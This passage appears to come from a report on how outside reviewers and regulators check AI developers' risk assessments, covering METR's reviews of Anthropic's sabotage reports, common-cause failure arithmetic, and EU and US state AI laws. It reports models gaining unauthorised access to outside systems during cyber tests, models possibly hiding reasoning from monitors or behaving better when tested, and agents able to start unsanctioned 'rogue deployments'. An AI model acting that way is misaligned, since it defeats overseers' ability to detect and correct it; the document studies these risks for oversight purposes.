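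A reviewer also needs records showing where each safeguard was switched on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons were inactive on some of its traffic for eleven months from May 2025. Anthropic disclosed this itself. Even a careful test of the filters would not have revealed it.

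Some assumptions never appear in an assessment because its author takes them for granted. For its first review, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR listed the assumptions it was relying on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. One concerned the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

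METR also wanted to check the written answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, although these estimates were material to its conclusions.

### How hard anyone looked for incidents

Reviewers should be particularly careful with counts of zero. If an assessment reports no serious incidents, there may have been none, or the search may have been poor.

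In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber tests. It had found them with an AI-assisted search of about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and Anthropic found nothing else of similar or worse severity.

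The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR reviewed the sabotage report on that model in March, it agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Nobody yet knew about the January incident, so the record that reassured METR was less complete than it appeared. Knowing about the incident might not have changed METR's mind, since the model had been told it was in a simulation and a misconfigured test had connected it to the internet.

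### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a developer has two safeguards, the model's training and a separate filter, and each fails against 1 per cent of attackers. The developer multiplies 0.01 by 0.01 and reports that both fail against 1 attacker in 10,000. This is correct only if the failures are independent, which they are not when one trick defeats both safeguards, as in the earlier example.

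Reactor analysts often use the beta-factor model to allow for shared causes. Beta (β) is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause that disables both. If each safeguard fails with probability *p*, then:

P(both fail) = β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term covers the shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If 10 per cent of failures have a shared cause, the result is:

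0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081

Both safeguards now fail against about 1 attacker in 925, roughly 11 times the developer's figure. Almost all the risk comes from the first term. Even if only 1 per cent of failures had a shared cause, the risk would be about double the developer's figure.

Adding more safeguards of the same kind does little to reduce the risk. With a third safeguard, the developer's method would give a risk of 1 in a million. But if the shared cause can disable all three, the true figure would still be about 1 in 1,000. The developer would do better to replace one of the safeguards with something that works differently, such as a human check on the user's identity.

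A reviewer can estimate beta by collecting attacks that defeat the first safeguard and trying them on the second. Out of 200 such attacks, about 2 should get through if the safeguards are independent, and about 22 if a tenth of failures have a shared cause, so even a small test is enough to distinguish the two cases. But the test will miss causes that the testers do not think of, including mundane ones such as a configuration error that switches both safeguards off.

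Several arguments can fail for the same reason. METR noticed that Anthropic's arguments about three of the eight routes to harm in the Opus 4.6 report relied on the same alignment assessment, a set of tests for harmful goals. METR thought the model might recognise these tests as artificial and behave better in them than it otherwise would, which would weaken all three arguments. In August Anthropic concluded that severe and pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It gave four reasons, ranging from experience with earlier models to another alignment assessment, and claimed only that each made this "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four reasons can justify the stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason.

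### Finding the inputs that matter

A reviewer cannot check every number equally well, so it helps to know which ones could change the decision. Suppose the developer in the example expects two serious attackers a year and thinks that 5 per cent of those who get the model's help would cause a disaster. If the safeguards fail independently, the yearly risk is 2 × 0.0001 × 0.05, or 1 in 100,000. If 10 per cent of failures have a shared cause, the risk is about 1 in 9,250. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, this correction alone is enough to put the risk slightly over the limit.

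The reviewer then changes one input at a time, using the lowest and highest values that the evidence allows, and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | Range | Yearly risk at the low end | Yearly risk at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of failures with a shared cause | 1% to 30% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Serious attackers a year | 0.5 to 5 | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Attackers who cause a disaster once helped | 2% to 10% | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 4,600 |
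| Failure rate of each safeguard | 0.5% to 2% | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 4,300 |

In this invented case, the developer left out the shared cause, which matters most. It probably spent most of its effort measuring the failure rate of each safeguard, even though those rates matter least. The reviewer should spend the next week trying the same attacks on both safeguards. Changing one input at a time can miss the effect of combinations, so the reviewer should also try a few plausible cases in which several inputs are bad together.

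The reviewer should also rebuild the calculation from the written description. If the reviewer cannot reproduce the total, either the arithmetic is wrong or the description leaves something out. A reviewer who only changes a few cells in the developer's spreadsheet will keep any error in its formulas.

METR could do little of this with Anthropic's reports, because Anthropic states its conclusions in words such as "very low but not negligible", which leaves no total to recompute. METR complained in March that Anthropic had not given even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. It also wanted Anthropic to say which abilities a model would need for sabotage, so that someone could test for them.

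### What METR's reviews changed

METR grades each major claim in a report on whether the developer presented the evidence clearly and fully, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with it. It calls an objection minor if it is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, significant if it adds real uncertainty without changing the conclusion, and critical if it would probably change the conclusion.

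| Review | Access beyond the public report | Main disagreement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal material, written answers and one formal staff interview | The model might follow bad goals without writing down its reasoning | Anthropic revised its report, and METR's objections fell from 23 to 12 |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Unredacted report and answers to more than two dozen questions | The tests for harmful goals might be unreliable, and there was little evidence on the limits of the model's abilities | Anthropic's revision resolved two significant objections and six minor ones |
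| Automated research, May 2026 | Survey questions, results of internal monitoring and an internal review | The evidence did not support the conclusion | METR expected a correction to the survey result |
| Misalignment, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | METR questioned the method but accepted that the risk was low | METR made minor changes to its review after Anthropic's comments |
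| Automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold | Anthropic promised its own analysis of where it stood |

Anthropic responded to more objections in 2025 than the fall from 23 to 12 suggests, since some of the 12 were new. In March 2026 Anthropic clarified which abilities sabotage would require, as METR had asked. It also dealt with METR's objection that Anthropic had looked for dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, although they could arise in other stages of training.

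Anthropic's private answers to METR resolved some objections and raised others. Anthropic said that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems and probably overstated what Opus 4.6 could do. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. It is sensible to suspect other errors after learning of any mistake, including one that made the model look more dangerous.

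METR kept its original reviews alongside the updated ones in March and May, and listed the objections it had removed. Readers can see what Anthropic got wrong at first. If METR had published only the final versions, Anthropic's first drafts would have looked better than they were, and METR would have seemed to have found fewer problems.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk each time, but in May it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its agreement rested largely on its own tests and on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had automated a risky field of science. A regulator deciding whether to allow a release would not have had that evidence from public use.

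The October review was the least thorough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call it relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summed up the result as METR questioning the method while affirming that the risk was low. Anthropic had just raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

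The sharpest disagreement came from the November review. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set to warn of faster AI progress. METR had separately estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

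### Conclusions that readers cannot check

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish also said Anthropic had "redacted a lot", and that he accepted this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was speeding up the research would reveal commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR acknowledged that the redactions covered some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

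A reviewer may take in private facts and give the public a conclusion without them. Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering" on the forum LessWrong, though he does not mean it as an insult. His test is whether the conclusion depends on facts that the reviewer does not state. If METR writes that a company monitors a certain share of its agents, readers have to trust METR about one specific fact. If it writes only that the company's monitoring is adequate, they also have to trust its judgement of what is adequate.

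This matters less if a regulator can read the full version, or if the reviewer has no reason to flatter the company. METR, for example, takes no payment for these assessments. But a reader who sees only the conclusion cannot tell a thorough review from a superficial one.

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 involved a different compromise. METR wrote the assessment itself, covering four companies between 16 February and 16 March, rather than correcting a developer's draft. It asked whether AI agents working inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to cause serious harm. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without people knowing. METR prepared a private report for each company, and the companies then approved the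 use of their non-public evidence, according to METR's explanation reposted in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

Buck says METR deliberately made the four companies very hard to compare. Companies will probably share more if they know a bad result will not appear beside a rival's good one. The public learns about the general level of risk, but a regulator would need the private reports to know which company to act against.

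A reviewer must also decide what to assume about evidence that a company withholds. If the reviewer makes a best guess, a company with something to hide does better by staying silent. If the reviewer assumes the worst, the estimate may be wrong, and people inside the company will know it. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a website that rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. This made the ratings less credible to some Google DeepMind employees. The reviewer could publish both a best estimate and one that assumes the missing evidence is unfavourable. A regulator should compare the second estimate with the limit, because the company can improve that estimate by handing over the evidence.

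### Proposals for deeper reviews

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, published in October 2026, proposes that outside assessments have three parts. On alignment, assessors would examine a developer's internal incidents and ask whether training might be suppressing evidence of something worse. On control, they would ask whether the company's agents could cause serious harm without being caught. The third part covers how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

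The alignment part applies the lesson of the 2025 checklist. A falling number of incidents may mean that the model is behaving better or that it has learned to hide its behaviour, so an assessor has to look at how the company responded to earlier incidents. If the company trained the model to avoid whatever the monitors had caught, the later count is weaker evidence that the model is behaving better.

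Apollo Research would instead start with the four claims about subversion that it wants developers to be able to make, and the assessor would look for evidence against each one. This gives the review a clear question and makes it harder for either side to settle for vague reassurance, but a danger outside the agreed claims may get no attention. A review that starts from incidents can find dangers nobody had described, but only if they have already left some trace. A developer with a very capable model would do well to accept both kinds of review.

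Both approaches suit the review of a safety case. The reviewer looks for the step that the conclusion depends on most and that has the least support. Some outside reviewers have already done this without privileged access. Buck lists an external review of a Google DeepMind safety case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, and classifies the review as based on facts that readers can see.

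A developer that writes its own safety case chooses the order of the argument and which doubts to mention. A reviewer who follows that order may end up suggesting improvements to an argument they should have rejected. A regulator could instead appoint a rival team to argue that the system is unsafe. This team would have the same access as the developer's team and would write the most plausible account it could of how the system might cause a catastrophe. The regulator would read both cases and question both teams.

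Anthropic has taken some steps toward adversarial review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was published with an internal review by two colleagues and a review by METR. The internal reviewers had good access and were free to criticise the report, but they worked for Anthropic and were not trying to establish the opposite conclusion. The August 2026 report also contains a review by Claude, which may catch inconsistencies but is a questionable check on a report about whether Claude models can be trusted.

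A rival team could write a frightening scenario for any system, so it should estimate the scenario's probability by the same method as the developer and name the evidence that would refute the scenario. If the team's strongest argument for danger still gives a risk far below the limit, that is more reassuring than a favourable review. Rival teams would be expensive, and the regulator would need staff able to judge between two technical arguments, so they make most sense for the few models that could do the most damage.

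### The Davis-Besse decision

The NRC's decision to let the Davis-Besse plant keep running is an example of a review that failed at several points. In 2001, inspectors found cracks at other American plants in the metal nozzles that pass through a reactor's lid. The NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop the following spring, and supported its request with a risk estimate. The two sides settled on a date of 16 February 2002.

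When workers examined the lid in March, they found that boric acid in leaking coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. A stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

In 2004 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the NRC's decision process lacked credibility. The NRC had no specific guidance on whether to shut down a plant, so its staff used guidance written for approving changes to a plant's licence. They did not always follow that guidance, and mostly did not record how they had applied it. The risk estimate was flawed and too low, but it was still higher than the level of risk the NRC generally accepted.

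The seven checks would have given an NRC reviewer several chances to stop this. Comparing the scope with the standard would have shown that the standard was for a different kind of decision. A search for missing scenarios might have turned up corrosion, since the staff were mainly asking how likely a cracked nozzle was to break. Someone writing the record would have had to explain why a figure above the usual limit was acceptable. A better estimate alone would not have been enough, because the NRC already had an estimate that should have worried it.

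### Signs of a weak review

The easiest sign of a weak review to spot is that no numbers changed. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 inputs, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of needing a correction. A reviewer who catches every error will still find nothing to correct about 12 per cent of the time, so one clean review is unremarkable. Five in a row would happen by chance only about once in 38,000 times. A regulator that sees such a run should suspect that the reviewer is missing errors before it credits the developer with making none. It can test this by planting a few errors in an assessment and counting how many the reviewer finds.

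Conclusions that rest on undisclosed facts are a weaker warning sign, because some secrecy is legitimate. Secrecy is more worrying when the reviewer does not say which conclusions depend on the hidden facts, or when the developer can block publication of the review. Anthropic could have blocked METR's reviews in March, May and October 2026, but did not. In March and May, METR was at least free to tell people that a review was under way, so they might have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wanted to move to a system in which developers could redact text but not veto publication.

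Lack of time is harder to see from outside, so reviewers should publish their dates. METR had about ten weeks for its 2025 review. In 2026 it received the Opus 4.6 report on 11 February and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Two weeks is enough to read a report on eight routes to harm, ask two dozen questions and find weak arguments, but not to repeat the experiments. A METR employee spent three weeks that spring attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and METR reports that he found several new vulnerabilities, which a reviewer could not have found by only reading Anthropic's description of those systems.

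## Legal powers and staffing for the regulator's check

A reviewer can find a serious error in a risk assessment, but only a public body with legal powers can make the developer correct it or withhold the model. By December 2026 the European Commission had such powers over frontier models. Three American states had passed laws requiring developers to assess their own models and publish summaries, while the federal government relied on voluntary agreements.

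### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is classed as posing such risk unless its developer can show otherwise. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

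Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Under its safety and security chapter, the developer writes the assessment. For each systemic risk, the developer works out how the harm could happen, estimates its probability and severity, and compares the result with criteria it set itself. This is closer to a PRA than anything the American states require. But the developer may give its estimate in words, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. A regulator can't compare that with a numerical limit, and two developers may mean different things by "unlikely".

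The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second applies if the developer looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic because so few organisations can do the work, but a developer can easily meet it by offering poor terms. The Commission could make it harder to abuse by keeping its own list of available evaluators.

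The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the developer's report by the time the model goes on the market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The public may see only a summary. The developer does not need the Office's approval before release.

The Commission can demand documents afterwards, and it can evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts for this and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

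### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the text), and it has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026, an alert from the law firm Wiley). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that SB 315 goes significantly further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year.

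The main duties in all three states fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it tests for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks and uses outside assessors. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. It must also send a state office a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months.

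The three laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
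- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Kaplan and Garrick define risk by its scenarios, their probability and the damage they would cause. The states have specified the scenarios and the damage but not the probability. "Foreseeable and material" could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and none of the laws requires the developer to state a probability.

The definition handles the problem of comparison better. It excludes risks from information that people could get in much the same form elsewhere, but other general-purpose AI models don't count as alternative sources. A developer therefore cannot excuse dangerous instructions on the grounds that a competitor's model, or its own previous model, already gives them.

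Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so developers need not fear a penalty for an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong. The exception would probably also protect estimates that favour the developer, as the German banks' estimates favoured the banks, because an estimate can be skewed without anyone lying.

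A state attorney general can also seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework. This gives the framework some force but makes specific promises riskier to publish than vague ones. A developer can change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The state penalties are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the same maximum for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01 per cent of revenue, whereas the EU's 3 per cent penalty would be $300 million. If delaying a model by a month would cost that company $50 million in sales, it could pay the state penalty many times over and still gain by releasing early.

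New York also prohibits a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a safety licence, this provision gives officials no power to refuse a complete statement because the model is dangerous.

The final law is weaker than earlier versions. The original bill would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before passage, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the 2026 amendment replaced that version with the present text. The state office can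 still add reporting requirements through its own rules.

### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the Illinois law. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires this, according to the law firm Cooley's guide, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text before final passage), sets out detailed terms for the audit. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the developer's publications, but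 the developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material departures, assesses the developer's internal controls and lists the auditor's own conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

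The Illinois audit checks compliance. The auditor can establish that the developer tested for the abilities named in its framework and considered the results before release. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether the developer chose the right thresholds or whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a developer with a thorough procedure and a bad risk estimate could still receive a perfect report. A nuclear peer reviewer grades the technical quality of each part of a PRA.

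The developer also picks the auditor and can switch to another the next year, as factories in Gujarat could under the original rules. The state would do better to assign auditors.

It also matters whether officials can read the whole audit, because those who see only a redacted copy cannot check whether the redactions are justified. Under the engrossed text, the developer would send the state only a redacted copy, and officials who asked for access would also see a redacted version. According to Cooley's account of the enacted law, the developer publishes a redacted version and gives "the audit report" to the state emergency agency and the attorney general.

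Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing weak governance and unresolved risks, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. Developers have reason to follow this advice, but if their lawyers put the most candid discussions of risk under privilege, auditors may never see them.

### California's plans for auditors

California has started to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to use them. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that, under the first of two laws enacted on 9 September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency must act by 2028 to choose and regulate "independent verification organizations", which must have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency will consult working groups on standards, and each organisation will report yearly to the agency and the legislature.

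According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the second law sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, nobody may sell or conduct the audits the law covers without registering. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

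An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to CalMatters, the enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply for one as soon as their work on it ends.

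The legislators also dropped a larger incentive from SB 813. Under the original bill, if an approved private body had certified a developer's model and someone later sued the developer for injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. This would have encouraged developers to seek certification voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient certifier.

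According to CalMatters' summary, neither law requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor. *SB 813*, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, described two kinds of audit, one that checks compliance with state law and one that assesses a model against an "advanced safety standard". The second could eventually include reviewing a PRA, if the working groups write a standard that calls for it.

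### Federal proposals

The federal government has no powers equivalent to the Commission's. In September 2026 the president and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and no official can enforce it in court. Quartz reported that an executive order earlier that year called for developers to give the government voluntary access to models before release.

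Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the premature development of superintelligence, describes the bill's main provisions and supports it in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). Before deploying an advanced system, developers would have to give a new Department of Energy programme detailed information about it, including its data, architecture and weights (the numerical settings that training produces). The programme would study dangers such as loss of control and attacks on infrastructure.

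Under this bill the government would do its own assessment, which is rare among the regimes and proposals described here. According to MIRI, however, a developer that handed over its information could go ahead regardless of what the programme found. Within 360 days, the department would recommend to Congress a permanent system, which could include licensing or a new agency. MIRI also objects that the bill does not require disclosure before training or internal use. A regulator that sees a model only just before its release may have missed months of internal use.

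In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that Congress go further and let the government block or delay dangerous releases. According to Quartz, developers would have to test their models, publish summaries and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review the findings. The rules would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the state threshold, if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Penalties would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

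Anthropic has an interest in these rules because it already pays for safety tests and outside reviews, so compliance would cost it less than it would cost some of its competitors. But the rules would also let officials stop Anthropic's own releases, which none of the three state laws does. Anthropic wants the state laws to stand unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous as its proposal. The engrossed Illinois text similarly let a developer comply through a federal law instead, but only if that law also required equivalent independent audits.

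| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Who sees the assessment | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions, and the Commission's own evaluations | The AI Office, and the public in summary | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 | In force | None required | The public and a state office, in summary | Fines only |
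| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | None required | The public and a state office, in summary | Fines, and a ban on operating without a filed statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | The public and a state agency, in summary, plus the audit report | Fines, and a similar filing rule in the engrossed text |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | A Department of Energy programme | The department | No release before disclosure |
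| Anthropic's proposal | Proposed | At least one independent evaluator | The public, in summary | The government could block or delay a release |

The developer writes its own assessment under every regime in the table except the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and none of them requires a numerical probability.

### Staff, pay and tools

Legal powers achieve little if nobody in the agency can tell a good assessment from a bad one. Four public bodies show how much this ability varies.

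| Body | Size or funding | Technical tools | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | About 2,800 staff and $940 million in 2025 | Its own risk models of every operating plant | Licences, inspections and orders to shut down |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Outside testing contracts and a panel of independent scientists | Demands for information, model evaluations, restrictions and fines |
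| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff in 2025 | Its own tests and Inspect, a free software package for running them | None over developers, which cooperate voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | $10 million from Congress for 2024, under its earlier name | Its own tests, including of Chinese models | None over developers, which cooperate voluntarily |

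The figures are not strictly comparable, because the NRC also oversees fuel factories and the medical and industrial use of radioactive material, and many of the AI Office's staff promote European AI or work on other parts of the Act. Even so, the Commission, which can withdraw a model from the market, has far fewer specialists than a nuclear regulator. The British institute can test models but cannot make a developer change one.

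Apollo's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years. If five developers each released four important models a year, a regulator that checked every model this thoroughly would need roughly 40 full-time specialists. The AI Office could create 40 posts, but it would be much harder to fill them with people who understand frontier training and are willing to work for the government. The regulator could instead examine a sample, as British nuclear inspectors do. Full checks of the five riskiest models would take about ten people.

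Pay is a large part of the difficulty in staffing a regulator. The ordinary ceiling on American civil service salaries was $195,200 in 2025, and the British institute advertised packages of up to about £145,000. Frontier developers offer experienced researchers far more, especially when the offer includes shares. Governments can compensate with interesting work, access to several companies' models and short secondments. But if staff leave for a developer after two years, the regulator loses people it has trained to the companies it checks.

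Contractors can fill some staffing gaps. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help on AI safety. The regulator still needs its own staff to write the contracts, question the results and notice when a contractor has missed something. The FAA's experience with Boeing shows the risk of delegating technical work while keeping too few engineers to supervise it.

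Some of the money will go on administration. California's agency estimated that running a register of auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which dealt with an earlier version of the law. The higher figure equals what Congress gave the whole American AI institute in 2024, and the people running a register do not test models.

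### Fees on industry

American law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, from the companies it regulates. A company that asks for a specific service, such as a review of a new design, pays by the hour. The rate was a little over $300 in 2025, so a 10,000-hour review costs the applicant about $3 million. Yearly fees on licensees cover most of the rest and come to around $5 million for each operating reactor.

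These fees threaten independence less than an auditor's fee does. A plant owner that dislikes a decision can't take its business to another regulator or refuse to pay. Congress also sets the NRC's budget, so a lenient decision doesn't earn the agency more money.

Plant owners still have a reason to lobby Congress for a smaller NRC budget, because they pay for every additional inspector, and they can present this as a complaint about waste. The NRC's income also depends on the number of companies it can charge. When reactors close, the remaining owners must pay more or the agency must shrink, even if the work at each plant is unchanged. Congress has limited the yearly fee per reactor, which protects owners but adds to the pressure on the agency.

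Under hourly charges, an applicant with an unusual design pays more because the staff need longer to understand it. This discourages new companies and gives the applicant a reason to call every further question excessive. In 2024 Congress passed a law that lowers the hourly rate for companies applying to build advanced reactors.

New York will charge large frontier developers a proportionate share of the cost of administering its law, and the engrossed Illinois text contains a similar charge. With so few developers paying, the amount each owes could change sharply. If five developers shared a $50 million budget equally, each would pay $10 million. If one stopped training frontier models, the others would pay $12.5 million each. If fees were instead based on revenue, one very large company might provide half the budget and expect considerable attention from the regulator in return.

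A government can reduce these risks by fixing the budget for several years at a time, keeping a reserve and paying for part of the work from general taxation. The public funds should cover research and the regulator's own risk models, because those are the easiest for an industry to call unnecessary. Developers can reasonably pay for checks on their own models.

### What the regulator can do with a result

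Suppose the regulator has a competently reviewed PRA with an estimate close to the limit. The law could give the regulator one of four powers: to receive a notification, approve the release on conditions, grant or refuse a licence, or order a developer to stop.

Under **notification**, the developer tells the regulator what it found and releases the model without waiting for approval. The American states have mostly chosen this approach. It is quick, needs few staff, and prevents officials from delaying a harmless model through caution or slowness. Officials also build up a record of assessments to compare. But California, New York and Illinois let a developer publish its risk summary on the day of release, so officials may learn of a danger at the same moment as the people who could exploit it. Notification works best with a waiting period. If developers had to file 30 days before release,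 officials could at least ask questions and warn other parts of the government.

Under **conditional approval**, the regulator lets the release go ahead with restrictions, such as identity checks for users of biological tools, a limited group of customers, or a date by which the developer must produce more evidence. This suits uncertain risk estimates, because the developer can earn wider permission by reducing the uncertainty. Someone has to check that the developer keeps to the conditions, because a safeguard can be off for months without outsiders knowing, as Anthropic's biological filters were on some of its traffic. Conditions are useless once a developer has published a model's weights, since anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, so a regulator should demand much stronger evidence before allowing a developer to publish weights.

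Under a **licence** requirement, nobody may release the model, or perhaps train it, until the regulator agrees. The developer has to prove its case, and it has a strong incentive to provide good evidence because it can't sell the model if its application is incomplete. The NRC has used this incentive for decades.

Licensing would delay new models. Even a review held to the 18-month limit that President Trump set for new reactor applications would last longer than several generations of frontier models. Licensing can also protect established companies, which can afford the lawyers and know the officials. Those officials may become reluctant to refuse a company they have dealt with for years. A licence that covers only release would not cover harm that a model causes while its developer is using it internally. Covering that risk would mean requiring permission before extensive internal use.

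With the power to **order a stop**, the regulator lets developers release models without prior approval and steps in when it finds a serious danger. The EU has this power. Safe models face no delay, and officials can concentrate on the few that worry them. But the regulator has to prove its case, often with less information than the developer and while the model is already in use. It also has to be willing to act. The NRC was not willing at Davis-Besse, and an AI regulator would also be tempted to wait if millions of people used the model at work.

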